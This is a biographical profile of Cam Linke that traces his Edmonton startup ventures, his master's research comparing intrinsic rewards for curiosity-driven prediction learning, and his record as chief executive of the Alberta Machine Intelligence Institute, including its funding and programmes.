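# Cam Linke: from Startup Edmonton to chief executive of Amii

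## Who is Cam Linke, and what did he build in Edmonton before he worked in AI?

Cam Linke is a Canadian technology entrepreneur who has been chief executive of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), in Edmonton, since November 2019. Before he worked in artificial intelligence, he spent most of the decade after his first degree organising events for software developers, helping to start a support organisation and a seed fund for new companies, and running a very small software firm. He then took a master's degree in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to gain more reward.

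Amii is a non-profit AI institute that grew out of a University of Alberta centre founded in 2002. It is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, alongside Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The federal government supports AI research and its application through the three institutes under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which it launched in 2017.

### A commerce graduate in software

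Linke earned a Bachelor of Commerce at the University of Alberta in 2007 and played quarterback for its football team, the Golden Bears, according to Amii's *Cam Linke Recognized with U of A Horizon Award* (2023). His official biography, Amii's *Cam Linke*, also lists a job as product manager at Nexopia, a social network for young people, but gives no dates. In 2008, about eight months into an internship that was meant to last two years, he quit to start an event series, as the Edmonton magazine Edify reported when it put him on its Top 40 Under 40 list in 2011.

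This was a slightly odd choice for a business graduate in an oil province. When Linke was 29, the Global News article *Edmonton's startup culture gaining maturity* presented him as an example of the commerce students who passed up energy jobs. He told the reporter that some of his generation did not want to "design a flow valve for the next 60 years of their lives".

By then he was chief executive of Touch Metric, a company he had joined after others started it. Its software replaced paper surveys and clipboards. An interviewer at a trade show or an inspector on a site entered answers on a mobile device, the software could attach a photograph, a location and a time, and the client saw the results immediately. *Alberta's Advanced Technology Companies 2013* (2013), a directory of the province's technology firms, names Sean Healy as founder and 2009 as the founding year. It lists two employees,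 prices from $25 a month, 80 per cent of the business outside Canada and no outside investors. Apple was among the clients, according to Edify. So Linke was running a two-person firm with some impressive customers, which is decent evidence that he could sell software but not much evidence of how he would manage a large organisation. His experience there fits the advice he gave the magazine, that "just time and sweat can get something from prototype to product".

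### DemoCamp

The event series was DemoCamp Edmonton, which used a format from Toronto. People who were building software demonstrated it to an audience of other developers.

The first evening was on 26 March 2008, and Mack Male, a local software entrepreneur who blogs as mastermaq, wrote about it the next morning. He counted about sixty people in a basement room of the university's business school, some of them standing along the back walls. Six companies presented, and Male thought they talked too much and demonstrated too little. Most of the audience were developers, but there were also a few investors, three or four students and one city councillor, Don Iveson, who was mayor when the city fell out with some of the same people a decade later. Most people went to a pub afterwards. One presenter commented on Male's post that it had felt good to show the company's applications for the first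 time after more than a year of working in the dark.

Amii calls Linke the founder of DemoCamp Edmonton. But in his post, Male thanked "Cam, Mark, Kevin, and all the other organizers", so Linke was the founder in the sense that he was prominent among the evening's several organizers.

Male continued to report on the series for years, and his posts in the months before mastermaq's *Startup Edmonton announces a new home for creative innovation in the Mercer Warehouse* describe the format it had settled into by late 2011. Each presenter had seven minutes to demonstrate and three for questions. Organisers made announcements while the next presenter plugged in, and there was always an after-party. More than 200 people registered for the fifteenth event, in September 2011. The presentations that night included Jobber, administration software for painters, landscapers and other small trades, and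 Male's own half-working attempt to control a living room by voice. He valued this mixture, and said he liked the demonstrations that would never become companies.

In August 2009, Linke wrote in a comment on another of Male's posts, *Taking Edmonton's Technology Community to the Next Level* (mastermaq), that one of the main aims of DemoCamp was to get people in the same industry to share ideas and experience. He added that a stronger community "forces the government to step up and get involved", or in some cases to get out of the way.

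### From an evening event to an organisation

Linke was commenting on a post about funding, in which Male criticized TEC Edmonton, a joint venture of the University of Alberta and the Edmonton Economic Development Corporation (EEDC), the city's development agency. TEC Edmonton turned university research into businesses, and nearly all its deals centred on patents. Male argued that this did not help software developers, for whom patents meant little. Developers could already trade ideas at DemoCamp, but they could not provide very small investments with mentoring, as Y Combinator and TechStars did in the United States.

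Male's readers mostly accepted his diagnosis but disagreed about who should pay. Male wanted the public agencies to move money out of programmes he considered inefficient. One reader replied that public money was short, and that local people should put in their own money first and let the city follow once they had something to show. Another thought any government fund would require too much paperwork for such small sums. A third, who had worked in Silicon Valley, doubted that money was the main problem and wrote that Edmonton had inventors but lacked entrepreneurs.

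Startup Edmonton held its first event at the end of that year, an evening of drinks for a few dozen founders and funders. In 2010 it held the first Launch Party, where ten local companies set up tables and pitched to about 250 people. Writing about the two evenings in mastermaq's *Recap*, Male thanked Linke both times, along with Ken Bautista, a local entrepreneur with an online history and science game for children, and others. Edify names Bautista as Linke's co-founder. In early 2012, Male credited "Ken, Cam, Sam, and Tiffany" with seeing that DemoCamp belonged to something bigger. Global News called Bautista the chief executive. It seems that Linke helped found the organisation, Bautista led it, and Linke ran Touch Metric at the same time.

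In 2011 Startup Edmonton offered mentoring, workspace and an accelerator, a short programme that pushes new companies towards a first product. It had $120,000 of city money. Its rationale, Male wrote on mastermaq, was that Edmonton investors were reasonably good at backing companies that already had momentum, but too few viable products reached them. DemoCamp showed there were plenty of ideas. Startup Edmonton therefore planned to bring people together at events, hold weekends for building prototypes, and then put the promising prototypes through the accelerator. It also announced a goal of investing in 500 entrepreneurs within five years. This almost certainly did not mean cash, since the accelerator planned for no more than thirty companies.

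On 5 December 2011 Startup Edmonton became a non-profit company with a board of eleven. Male was on the board, so he was an insider by then at the latest, and his enthusiasm should be given less weight. The other members included the chief executive of TEC Edmonton, which Male had attacked two years earlier, and Brad Ferguson, a consultant who soon became chief executive of EEDC.

According to Edify, Bautista saw the top floor of the Mercer Warehouse, a 1911 building on 104 Street, in November 2011 and immediately wanted it as a permanent home for Startup Edmonton. The organisation announced in early 2012 that it would move in that spring. Workers stripped the white paint off the brick, and the finished floor had 72 desks for rent and room for about 100 people to drop in. Bautista said the open plan was meant to create "random collisions".

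### The Flightpath deal

Linke and Bautista set up Flightpath Ventures, a for-profit company alongside the non-profit, in response to Male's complaint about seed money. Justine Barber, one of the founders it backed, had left a job with the city to sell made-to-measure boots online with her sister Kendall. She told Global News that their company, now called Poppy Barley, received $15,000 and office space from Flightpath in return for 6 per cent of its shares.

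If $15,000 buys 6 per cent, the whole company is worth $15,000 ÷ 0.06, or $250,000, which is $235,000 before the new cash. Counting the office space would raise the implied value slightly. The plan was for ten such deals a year for three years, which would cost $450,000 in cash, before any salaries or mentoring. To get that money back from 6 per cent stakes, the thirty companies together would have to be worth $7.5 million when the fund sold, and more if later investors had diluted its shares. One good company could be worth that much even if the other twenty-nine failed.

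The cash was enough to pay a developer for a few months at most. Barber valued the programme's other support more. Neither sister had a technical background, and the programme gave them access to people who knew about website design and marketing.

Accounts of the fund give different start dates because Linke and Bautista set up the company in 2011 but began investing in 2012. Edify reported in 2011 that they had started the company "this year" but had yet to secure its funding. A few months later, Male listed the launch of Flightpath and its first class of companies among the things to expect in 2012. Amii dates the fund to 2012, as does *Flightpath Ventures relaunches as members-only network*, an article from the local news outlet Taproot Edmonton.

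Amii and Taproot Edmonton name the same three Flightpath investments as successes: Poppy Barley; Samdesk, which monitors social media; and DrugBank, an online database of drug information. Neither says how many companies Flightpath backed or what its investors got back. Three successes would be a remarkable record for a seed fund that made five investments but a fairly ordinary one for a fund that made thirty, so these accounts don't show how well Flightpath did. Bautista revived the Flightpath name in 2023 for a private club for founders and investors, with memberships at $49.99 and $299.99 a month. Linke appears in that story only as co-founder of the original Flightpath.

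### The city takes over

EEDC acquired Startup Edmonton in 2014. In its section of the city's 2015 budget, EEDC gave the new branch three full-time staff and planned to raise the branch's spending from $300,000 to $810,000. It expected $500,000 from membership fees, sponsorship and other outside funding, so the net cost to the city would rise only from $300,000 to $310,000. The $310,000 was still more than twice the municipal funding in 2011. The budget's list of programmes includes DemoCamp, Launch Party and Flightpath.

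Three years later EEDC had become worried. In the summer of 2017 it hired a consultant to interview the heads of more than thirty technology companies, and held at least thirty further conversations with founders, investors and community leaders. EEDC's *Fact Sheet*, which it issued in October 2018 to explain itself, describes a technology sector whose growth had "plateaued in recent years". Ferguson had written more bluntly in a confidential report that no Edmonton company had closed a major venture financing of more than $1 million in the year to August 2017. He proposed, among other things, a new downtown innovation hub, and in September 2018 EEDC signed a conditional offer to lease 47,000 square feet in an office tower three blocks from the Mercer. Startup Edmonton would move there.

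Its members learned of this at a presentation in August 2018 and were furious. Only seven of the roughly fifty people EEDC had consulted were current members of Startup Edmonton. Sixteen members of the startup community wrote to the mayor and EEDC, calling the consultation flawed and asking for a halt. They included executives of Samdesk and DrugBank, two companies in which Flightpath had invested. Cheryll Watson, EEDC's vice-president for innovation, conceded that the order in which it had talked to people "has not been effective". Taproot Edmonton's *EEDC leased it, but will they come?* gives the fullest account.

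Beyond their complaint about manners, the members argued that the city's young companies lacked talent, capital and mentors, and that floor space would supply none of these. They also thought the Mercer worked because people ran into one another there over coffee or in the pub downstairs, and that an agency could not simply recreate this in an office tower. Supporters of the hub replied that Edmonton's companies were scattered and needed a focal point. James Keirstead, whose electronics firm had 40 employees, was thinking of renting space in the hub. Watson answered that a community had formed at the Mercer because people had a room there, so a bigger room could produce a bigger community. Her argument was better than her critics allowed, but she didn't account for DemoCamp, which had been filling rooms for almost four years before the Mercer opened.

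Entrepreneurs then took their objections to a committee of city council. In Global News' *Edmonton's tech community says EEDC is hurting not helping*, one of them called the plan a "lateral move" and a $1.5 million mistake. EEDC's own figure was $700,000 a year for staff, programmes and workspace. Another entrepreneur objected to the layers of agencies now between founders and any help. The following week, council stopped the plan and asked for an outside review of EEDC, according to Global News' *Edmonton City Council puts downtown innovation hub plan on hold*.

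Linke's recorded role in this is small. Taproot Edmonton lists him among the people consulted in 2017, as one of Startup Edmonton's original founders, but quotes nothing from him about the consultation or the move. There is no statement from him siding with the Mercer, though the letter's signatories and what he wrote in 2009 about governments getting out of the way might suggest that he did.

In May 2020 the city created a separate innovation agency, now called Edmonton Unlimited. According to the agency, within eighteen months it had absorbed both Startup Edmonton, which grew out of DemoCamp, and TEC Edmonton, which Male had accused of ignoring software.

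### What the totals measure

*Edmonton's Entrepreneurial Spirit Shines Through* (Ludwig, 2019) reports that members and alumni of Startup Edmonton had raised more than $111 million since 2009, and that its events, programmes and workshops had drawn more than 70,000 attendees. Ludwig was writing for Startup Genome, a research and advisory firm that counted EEDC's innovation division as a member and had carried out an assessment for EEDC. For 2019 alone, Explore Edmonton's *2019 Report to the community* credits the client companies of Startup Edmonton and a second centre with a combined $72 million of investment and 254 new jobs. Edmonton Unlimited's *Edmonton Launch Party Startups Raise Over 278M USD in Investment Since 2010* (2022) gives the largest figure, more than US$278 million raised by 115 companies after they launched at Launch Party.

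These figures all come from the organisation concerned or from someone with a reason to promote it. This is a minor problem, since there is no particular reason to think they are wrong. They also overlap. A member company could pitch at Launch Party and appear in two or three of the totals, so adding them together could count the same company more than once. The 70,000 attendees include repeat visits, so someone who went to every DemoCamp is counted many times.

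The larger difficulty is that all of them count what happened to companies that passed through, and none compares those companies with similar ones that did not. Launch Party picks about ten firms a year because they already look promising. One of the ten at the first Launch Party, in 2010, was Mailout Interactive, an email business that was already eight years old and had the City of Edmonton as a customer. One evening at a hotel is unlikely to explain everything such a firm raised or earned afterwards. A fairer test would follow the companies that applied to Launch Party or Flightpath and narrowly missed, and compare their results with those of the companies that got in.

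Without that, the best evidence of an effect is what founders say. Eric Warnke, whose company Mover was first spotted at a Launch Party and later sold to Microsoft, said in Explore Edmonton's report that founding, growing and selling it in Edmonton "wouldn't have been possible" without the community that groups such as Startup Edmonton had fostered. EEDC chose that quotation for its own annual report, which did not include founders who failed or who did well without ever going to the Mercer. Still, Warnke was in a position to know, and Barber had described similar help while her company was still new.

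## How did he move into AI research and come to lead Amii?

Linke joined Amii's board in 2015, two years before he began to study machine learning, according to BetaKit's *Cam Linke joins Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute as CEO*. The university centre did not take the name Amii or become a non-profit until 2017. His first AI papers date from 2019, so the board presumably wanted him for his experience at Startup Edmonton and Flightpath Ventures.

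In 2017 he returned to the university for a master's degree in computing science under Adam White and Richard Sutton. Edify's *The power of positive reinforcement* calls Sutton, who moved to Canada in 2003, the father of reinforcement learning. Sutton later won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, and discussed the research behind it with Linke in *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (Sutton and Linke, 2025). Linke told a press conference that Sutton had been "an incredible mentor to both his students and his community".

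### Running Amii as a student

Linke was Amii's interim executive director from May to October 2018, while he worked on his master's degree. He handed over to John Shillington. Amii's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute appoints John Shillington as CEO* (2018) introduced Shillington as the institute's first chief executive. He had more than 30 years' experience in technology and came from Cybera, a non-profit technical agency in Alberta, where he was a vice-president. On paper, he was a much more conventional choice than Linke, who was still a student and had run a two-person software firm.

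Shillington held the post for about a year. Linke took over in November 2019, but Amii didn't announce it until 15 April 2020. Amii's *Media Release* (2020) says he had spent the months in between working with its staff to rework the services it offered to companies. The release doesn't mention Shillington. BetaKit does, but gives no reason for the change. In *A Letter from Amii CEO Cam Linke*, dated the day of the announcement, Linke (2020) set the goal of making Amii the world's leading AI research institute by 2025.

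Bruce Johnson, who chaired the board, said he could think of "no person better positioned to solidify Alberta's place on the world stage". Sutton, by then Amii's chief scientific advisor, called Linke "one of Edmonton's bright, young minds" and said he was already changing how the institute dealt with businesses.

Both men had ties to Linke that could have biased them. He had been on the board for more than four years, and Sutton was still supervising his thesis. But they had also seen him run the institute for about five months in 2018 and another five since November, so they knew more about him than most boards know about a new chief executive. Their praise is reasonable evidence that he worked well with the people around him, though it was too early to judge his results.

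Linke defended his thesis in October 2020, according to Amii, so he had been chief executive for eleven months before he finished his degree.

### What to practise when nothing pays

Linke's main paper, *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), is about how a machine should spend its time when it has many things to learn and no outside reward. He wrote it as a student with Nadia Ady, Martha White, Thomas Degris and Adam White, and a manuscript for the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research followed in November 2020. The abstract of his thesis, *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2021), is nearly identical to the paper's.

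Most reinforcement learning relies on a reward from outside, such as points in a game. A robot with no task gets no such reward, but it could still learn a great deal, such as what each of its sensors will read next. It can only do one thing at a time, so it has to choose what to practise. One solution is an intrinsic reward, which the system computes from its own learning and tries to maximise. Barto, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, traces this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s.

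Researchers had proposed many intrinsic rewards since then, but had mostly demonstrated one mechanism at a time. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare many of them under the same conditions, which they made as simple as they could.

Their test problem has a single state, meaning that the system's surroundings offer the same choices at every step and no action leads anywhere new. There are four or eight actions. Each has a hidden target, which is a number to predict, and a predictor that holds one estimate of it. On each step the system picks an action and sees one sample of that action's target. The predictor then corrects its estimate by a simple rule:

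new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

The error is the sample minus the old estimate. With an estimate of 20, a sample of 30 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 21. The system then computes an intrinsic reward for the action and uses it to adjust how often it will pick that action. The other predictors keep their old estimates, even though their targets may have moved.

The aim is to minimise the average squared error over all the predictors and all the steps so far:

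average squared error = (1/t) × Σ over steps [ (1/N) × Σ over predictors (estimate − true mean)² ]

Here t is the number of steps and N is the number of predictors. The system cannot measure this quantity directly, because it gets only one sample per step, from one target, and the sample may be noisy. The intrinsic reward therefore has to serve as a proxy, and a bad proxy will lead the system to sample the wrong targets.

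The simplest version has four targets. One is constant and can be learned from a few samples. Two are distractors, which produce random noise with a fixed mean of zero and a variance of 1. The fourth is a drifter, which has no noise but moves at every step by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. After 100 steps without a new sample, the drifter will typically have moved by about 3 (the square root of 100 × 0.1), so its predictor needs regular updates throughout the experiment.

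A well-designed system would try every target, soon drop the constant one, drop the distractors once it had learned their mean, and then spend most of its time on the drifter. But it may keep returning to the distractors because they always produce a surprise. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a curious machine that never stops watching static.

### Fourteen ways to pay for learning

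Linke and his co-authors tested 14 intrinsic rewards. Most reward one of three things: surprise, such as the size of the latest error; progress, such as a fall in the error; or the amount of learning, whether or not it improves the prediction. They left four out of the results because those performed poorly, so the paper's conclusion covers only ten.

The simplest reward for the amount of learning is Weight Change, the size of the correction a predictor has made. The update rule makes this equal to the step size times the size of the error.

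Whether it works depends on the predictor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one target is pure noise and its predictor is typically wrong by 10. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each visit yields a reward of about 0.1 × 10 = 1, indefinitely. A drifting target whose predictor is typically wrong by 2 yields only 0.2, so the system chooses the noise. If the first predictor instead cuts its step size to 0.001 because it is not improving, the noise yields only 0.01 and the system switches to the drifting target, which still yields 0.2.

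Linke and colleagues call a predictor that adjusts itself in this way introspective. Theirs uses Autostep, an existing method that sets the step size based on the signs of recent errors. If the errors mostly have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind its target and Autostep keeps the step size large. If they keep switching between positive and negative, the predictor is reacting to noise and Autostep shrinks the step size. A constant target doesn't need this adjustment, because its error falls to zero and so does the reward.

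There is also some theory behind Weight Change. A Bayesian predictor keeps a probability distribution over the possible answers, and another of the 14 rewards, Bayesian Surprise, measures how far a new sample shifts that distribution. Its expected value equals the information gained. If the distribution is a bell curve with a fixed variance σ², the formula reduces to

surprise = (new estimate − old estimate)² ÷ 2σ²

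In this special case, the biggest correction is also the most informative. The predictors in the experiments were not Bayesian, and the derivation serves as motivation, without proof that it applies to them.

I think the paper's argument for relying on the predictors is better than the derivation because it doesn't need the special case. Someone could instead design a reward that stops when it detects a predictor fitting noise, but the predictor could use the same signal to correct its own learning.

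### How the rewards compared

Two algorithms used the rewards to choose actions. The main one, a gradient bandit, keeps a preference score for each action and raises it when the action's reward is above the running average. It converts the scores into probabilities, so even an unpromising action is sometimes tried. The other, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action, draws a value from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. It was run only on the four-target problem, to check that the conclusions did not depend on the gradient bandit, and the overall pattern was the same.

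They tried more than 50,000 combinations of reward and settings and ran each one 200 times, for over ten million runs in total. They then reported each reward at its best settings, which favors rewards with several settings to tune. Weight Change has none of its own, so its good results are a little more impressive than the comparison alone suggests.

With fixed step sizes, Weight Change failed in the four-target problem. The system kept returning to the distractors, as expected from the illustration. It found the drifter with some rewards based on averaged errors or on the variance of the predictions, but these needed careful tuning. One of them, Error Derivative, compares the average squared error in two periods. It produced the right behaviour at only one of the many pairs of period lengths tested.

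Autostep roughly halved the prediction error in every case, and Weight Change now led the system to the drifter. The paper gives these errors for five of the rewards, as the square root of the average squared error.

| Intrinsic reward | What it pays for | Error with Autostep |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Change | Size of the correction to the estimate | 0.108 |
| Unexpected Demon Error | Recent average error, relative to its usual spread | 0.109 |
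| Uncertainty Change | Change in the variance of the predictions | 0.110 |
| Error Derivative | Change in average squared error between two periods | 0.124 |
| Squared Error | Latest error, squared | 0.292 |

The top three rewards are practically tied. Error Derivative made the system choose almost uniformly among the four actions, but the system's error was only about 15 per cent higher than with the best reward. Better predictors therefore mattered much more here than the choice among reasonable rewards, though a bad reward could still increase the error a lot.

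In the next problem, the targets swapped roles without warning after 50,000 steps, and the experiment ran for another 100,000 with two drifters instead of one. Weight Change with Autostep also adapted to this change. The fixed-step results show why it is risky to judge such a system by its choices alone. With a very small step size, Unexpected Demon Error led the system to choose more sensibly, because the slow predictors lagged so far behind the drifters that the drifters became easy to spot. But the prediction error was 1.376, compared with 0.313 at the largest step size.

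The last problem gives the clearest evidence for Weight Change. It has eight targets: two constants, three distractors with variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, two drifters that move at different speeds, and a jumper. At each step the jumper has a 0.5 per cent chance of jumping by about 10, and it rises towards 50, then falls towards −50. The results are averages over 400 runs and include a system that picked actions at random.

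Weight Change did significantly better than random choice and every other reward in the comparison. The system first visited the constants, which began with large errors, and then the noisier distractors. It eventually settled on the jumper, followed by the two drifters. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether this was the best possible behaviour.

Bayesian Surprise, however, eventually sent the system to the jumper nearly 100 per cent of the time and did worse than random choice. This is awkward for the paper because Bayesian Surprise is one of its two examples of rewards for the amount of learning, along with Weight Change. The authors attribute the result to their approximation, which assumed bell-curve targets and a different kind of predictor from the one they used. They are probably right, but the experiments still support Weight Change with introspective predictors more firmly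 than they support the general principle of rewarding the amount of learning.

Autostep has a setting that might itself need tuning, which is how fast it adjusts the step size, but in the four-target problem the system preferred the drifter at every speed shown. The drawback of Autostep is that a predictor needs a fair amount of data to identify its errors as just noise, and meanwhile the system spends longer on the distractors.

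### Beyond a single state

The test problem has only one state, and each action teaches one predictor and has no later consequences. A robot that walks into the next room, by contrast, changes what it can learn there, and a single movement may improve many predictions at once. It may also have to pass through places that teach it little before it finds anything worth learning. Linke and his colleagues chose the simple setting deliberately, because the algorithms for harder ones bring complications that would have made the comparison less clear. They expected the method to still need little computation in larger systems, but said it was impossible to know whether it would work well there.

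Other researchers have since studied related questions in richer settings. Synced (2020) reported that a team from the Vector Institute, the University of Toronto and Google Brain compared three intrinsic objectives across seven agents, in three Atari games and Minecraft. All three objectives correlated more strongly with a measure of similarity to human behaviour than with any task reward. Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, examined how an agent can learn about its world by making many predictions. Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much weight a system should give to intrinsic reward.

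Linke co-wrote three other papers in 2019, which Amii lists in its announcement:

- *Investigating Curiosity for Multi-Prediction Learning*, a conference paper on the same question with the same four co-authors
- *Meta-descent for online, continual prediction*, on methods that adjust step sizes during learning, for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- *An Empirical and Conceptual Categorization of Value-based Exploration Methods*, a workshop paper that compares ways of exploring

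He is the first author of the curiosity paper and the main paper, and the third author of the other two. This is good output for a master's student, especially one who ran an institute for part of that time, but it is the work of a researcher in training. His co-authors included both of the professors named White and a scientist at DeepMind. In the main paper, Linke and his co-authors also thank Sutton for ideas that shaped the project early on. The degree gave Linke first-hand experience of the research that Amii exists to support, which he lacked when he joined its board.

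## What has Amii done under Linke, and how much of it can be credited to him?

The last of four aims in Linke's April 2020 letter was for Amii to become the world's leading AI research institute by 2025, but he gave no measure for it. He added the deadline, but Amii had already talked of making Alberta "the world's leading destination for AI and machine learning" when Shillington became chief executive in 2018.

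The nearest thing to a test is a university ranking, because Amii's research depends heavily on professors at the University of Alberta. The University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026) puts the university first in Canada and fifth in the world for AI research. It doesn't name the ranking, and a university is likely to quote one that flatters it. Fifth is still very good for Edmonton, but a ranking of universities presumably leaves out company laboratories such as Google DeepMind.

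The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which leads the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, describes the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at all three national institutes as the third-highest-impact AI research cluster in the world. If that ranking is right, Amii, which has under a quarter of those chairs, is very unlikely to rank first on its own.

So Linke probably missed the goal, although Amii has a good claim to be among the leaders in reinforcement learning. In December 2025, as the deadline passed, Amii (2025) described a different ambition from "a few years ago", with no deadline, to be the best place in the world for the best AI talent.

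### Professors, companies and courses

Amii supports research largely by paying for professors at the university, whom it counts as fellows, Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, or both. Its biggest such payment under Linke was $30 million for 20 new posts, which he announced in January 2023. Only five were in computing science, according to *Amii funds 20 new research chairs in AI at U of A* (Unland, 2023). The other fifteen combined AI with fields such as health and energy, or with Indigenous initiatives. The money also covered four existing positions. By May 2026 the university had hired 25 people, five more than planned.

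The announcement came a week after Alphabet confirmed that it was closing DeepMind's Edmonton office. The closure was a setback. In *Amii CEO Cam Linke* (2020), Linke had named DeepMind as an example of the innovative companies that had come to the city for its talent. He responded in 2023 that it was time to "double down on great, ambitious science".

Amii's second line of work is advising and training companies. Its scientists help a business judge whether a machine learning project is feasible and how hard it would be. They also train its employees and help it find new ones. Visionstate, an Edmonton firm that makes building management software, worked with Amii on using machine learning to organise tasks. Amii says the firm created two new products from that work, though neither was on sale at the time of the statement. Amii also runs programmes for new companies, which 311 startups had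 joined by the end of 2025, 99 of them that year.

The third line is public education, which has grown into a national programme.

### Who pays for it

Governments pay for a large part of this. The federal agreements below come from the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database, and the provincial one from the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work*.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
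|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | $2.75 million | 2019–2022 | AI and health data in the life sciences |
| Government of Canada | $28 million | 2022–2027 | Use of AI by companies, hospitals and public agencies |
| Government of Canada | $3.125 million | 2024–2027 | Use of AI by small and medium-sized Alberta businesses |
| Government of Canada | $19.7 million | 2025–2029 | Computing for AI research |
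| Government of Alberta | $50 million | Five years | Public services, health care, industry and training |

The first agreement dates from July 2019, four months before Linke took over. The list is incomplete, but adding more announcements could count some money twice. For example, the province's $50 million comes from five ministries, including health and education, so it may already include a $10 million health laboratory and a $2.7 million schools programme that Alberta announced with Amii in 2026.

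Alberta says it has invested about $100 million in Amii since 2002, or a little over $4 million a year. The new commitment is $10 million a year. Linke had started from a poor position. In November 2019, Research Money, a research policy publication, reported that a new provincial government had just cut support for the technology sector and innovation in its first budget.

It is much harder to find out what companies pay. Grant records don't include fees, and Amii's commercial income doesn't seem to be public. The Vector Institute publishes audited accounts, which show, for instance, that it held $21.6 million in cash in March 2025. Without similar accounts for Amii, it is hard to say whether companies' fees cover the cost of advising them. Some of this advice is clearly subsidized. Amii says the $3.125 million agreement will help 30 businesses, which is about $104,000 of public money for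 each.

The $28 million agreement ends in March 2027. A new federal strategy, AI for All, came out in June 2026 with $2.3 billion in spending. It includes about 70 more research chairs and $130 million to commercialise AI research, according to *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026). Amii, Mila and Vector will share in the spending.

### The claims of 2023

When the university gave Linke an award in October 2023, Amii listed his achievements as chief executive. Three of the claims include figures that can be updated.

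Amii said its Canada CIFAR AI Chairs had grown from 10 to 36. In May 2026, Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026) put the number at 32, but it also gave 32 as the number of Amii researchers CIFAR appointed or renewed in that round alone, so the total may be higher. Amii had 58 fellows and chairs combined at the end of 2025, and Alberta's government now counts 71.

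The federal programme was growing across the country, so Amii would have gained some chairs under almost anyone. CIFAR had named 80 chairs nationally by 2020 (CIFAR, 2020), and there were 143 by May 2026. If Amii had 10 of the 80 and had kept its share, it would now have about 18, but it has at least 32. Amii attributes its total to the hiring campaign it funded with the $30 million. But it already had 36 chairs in October 2023, nine months after Linke announced the campaign, so the campaign probably explains little of the rise from 10.

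The second claim was that industry partnerships had risen from fewer than 10 a year to more than 100. For its 2025 financial year, Amii reported 201 "product engagements" with 175 companies. The growth is probably real, but a product engagement may be smaller than a partnership. The starting figure is also a bit puzzling, because in September 2020 Linke named nine companies Amii had worked with, including Imperial Oil and Shell's Scotford site, and called them "some of the many". Flightpath had backed two of the nine, DrugBank and Samdesk.

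Third, Amii credited Linke with working with Mila and Vector to secure $60 million for the three institutes. An equal split would have given Amii $20 million. In March 2025, an amendment added money and an extra year to Amii's federal agreement for industry work, which is now worth $28 million.

### Upper Bound

Amii's annual conference, Upper Bound, occupies the Edmonton Convention Centre for four days in May. Amii held AI Week in 2022 and counted it among the year's major successes (Amii, 2022). By October 2023, Amii was listing Upper Bound among the events Linke had established or supported.

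The 2025 conference was the first to sell out. Amii counted 7,000 attendees, including people who watched online, and received 1,426 applications from 26 countries for bursaries to attend. The 2026 conference also sold out, and Taproot Edmonton's *Tech Roundup* (2026) reports that the mayor, Andrew Knack, cited 11,000 attendees. If Knack counted the same way as Amii, attendance rose by more than half in a year. Since the 2025 conference was already full, much of any such increase was probably online or spread across more events.

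Upper Bound's programme mixes research talks with sessions for businesses, investors and teachers. In 2026 six investment firms pitched themselves to entrepreneurs, and Linke told the audience that "investors love to invest in lines, not dots". Governments also save announcements for the event. That year they included $24 million for chairs across the country and the provincial health laboratory. Upper Bound is much larger than a software demonstration for sixty people in a basement, but it is the part of Amii's work that most resembles the events Linke had spent years organising to bring developers, founders and funders together.

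### From online courses to a national programme

Amii was already teaching the public when Linke became chief executive. By September 2020, more than 80,000 people had taken its online courses over two years, and it had trained over 1,400 employees through its corporate and individual programmes. In 2023, it began making learning kits for schools and, with the university, launched an AI course open to any undergraduate.

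The first large private grant came in May 2025. Decoder.ca's *Amii* (2025) reported that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave $5 million for Amii to lead a group of 25 colleges and universities that would add AI to their teaching and reach 125,000 students. That is $40 a student, though Amii has since described the target as 125,000 students a year.

The consortium had 41 members by December 2025 and 57 in June 2026. *Amii Aims to Advance AI Readiness in Canada Through Unified National Strategy* (Thomas, 2026) put the number at 55 by the time of Upper Bound in May. Lecturers from member institutions work with Amii's staff on teaching packages for particular subjects. Amii (2026) said the first five, including those for nursing, early childhood education and computational biology, would reach classrooms that autumn. Members could also use a three-hour introduction to AI, which they had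 been piloting since December.

In October 2025 Amii launched a subscription service, AI Literacy for Everyone. It costs $139 a year and offers 12 hours of courses on machine learning and the responsible use of AI, with new material every week, according to Amii (2025). The university's continuing education department began offering it in May 2026. Subscriber numbers don't seem to be public.

Training for particular jobs costs far more per person. The federal government gave Amii $9 million in 2025 to train 5,000 energy workers. Amii later gave the figures as $10.4 million and nearly 6,000 workers, or more than $1,700 each.

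Alberta's $2.7 million schools programme followed in April 2026. Over three years, Amii will develop more of its learning kits and train teachers to use them. Amii (2026) expects the new kits to reach school boards by spring 2028, so it's too early to judge them.

On 9 September 2026, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, launched the National AI Literacy Initiative at Amii's offices. It has a budget of $13 million and three free courses, one each for post-secondary students, schoolteachers and the general public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) puts its expected reach at "up to" one million students and more than 50,000 teachers. Amii gives 2031 as the date for reaching the teachers.

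If the initiative meets both targets, it will cost about $12 a person, before counting anyone from the general public. It can be this cheap because much of the material already exists. The students' course is three hours long and builds on the Google-funded consortium's work, so Google.org seems to have paid for a good part of the groundwork.

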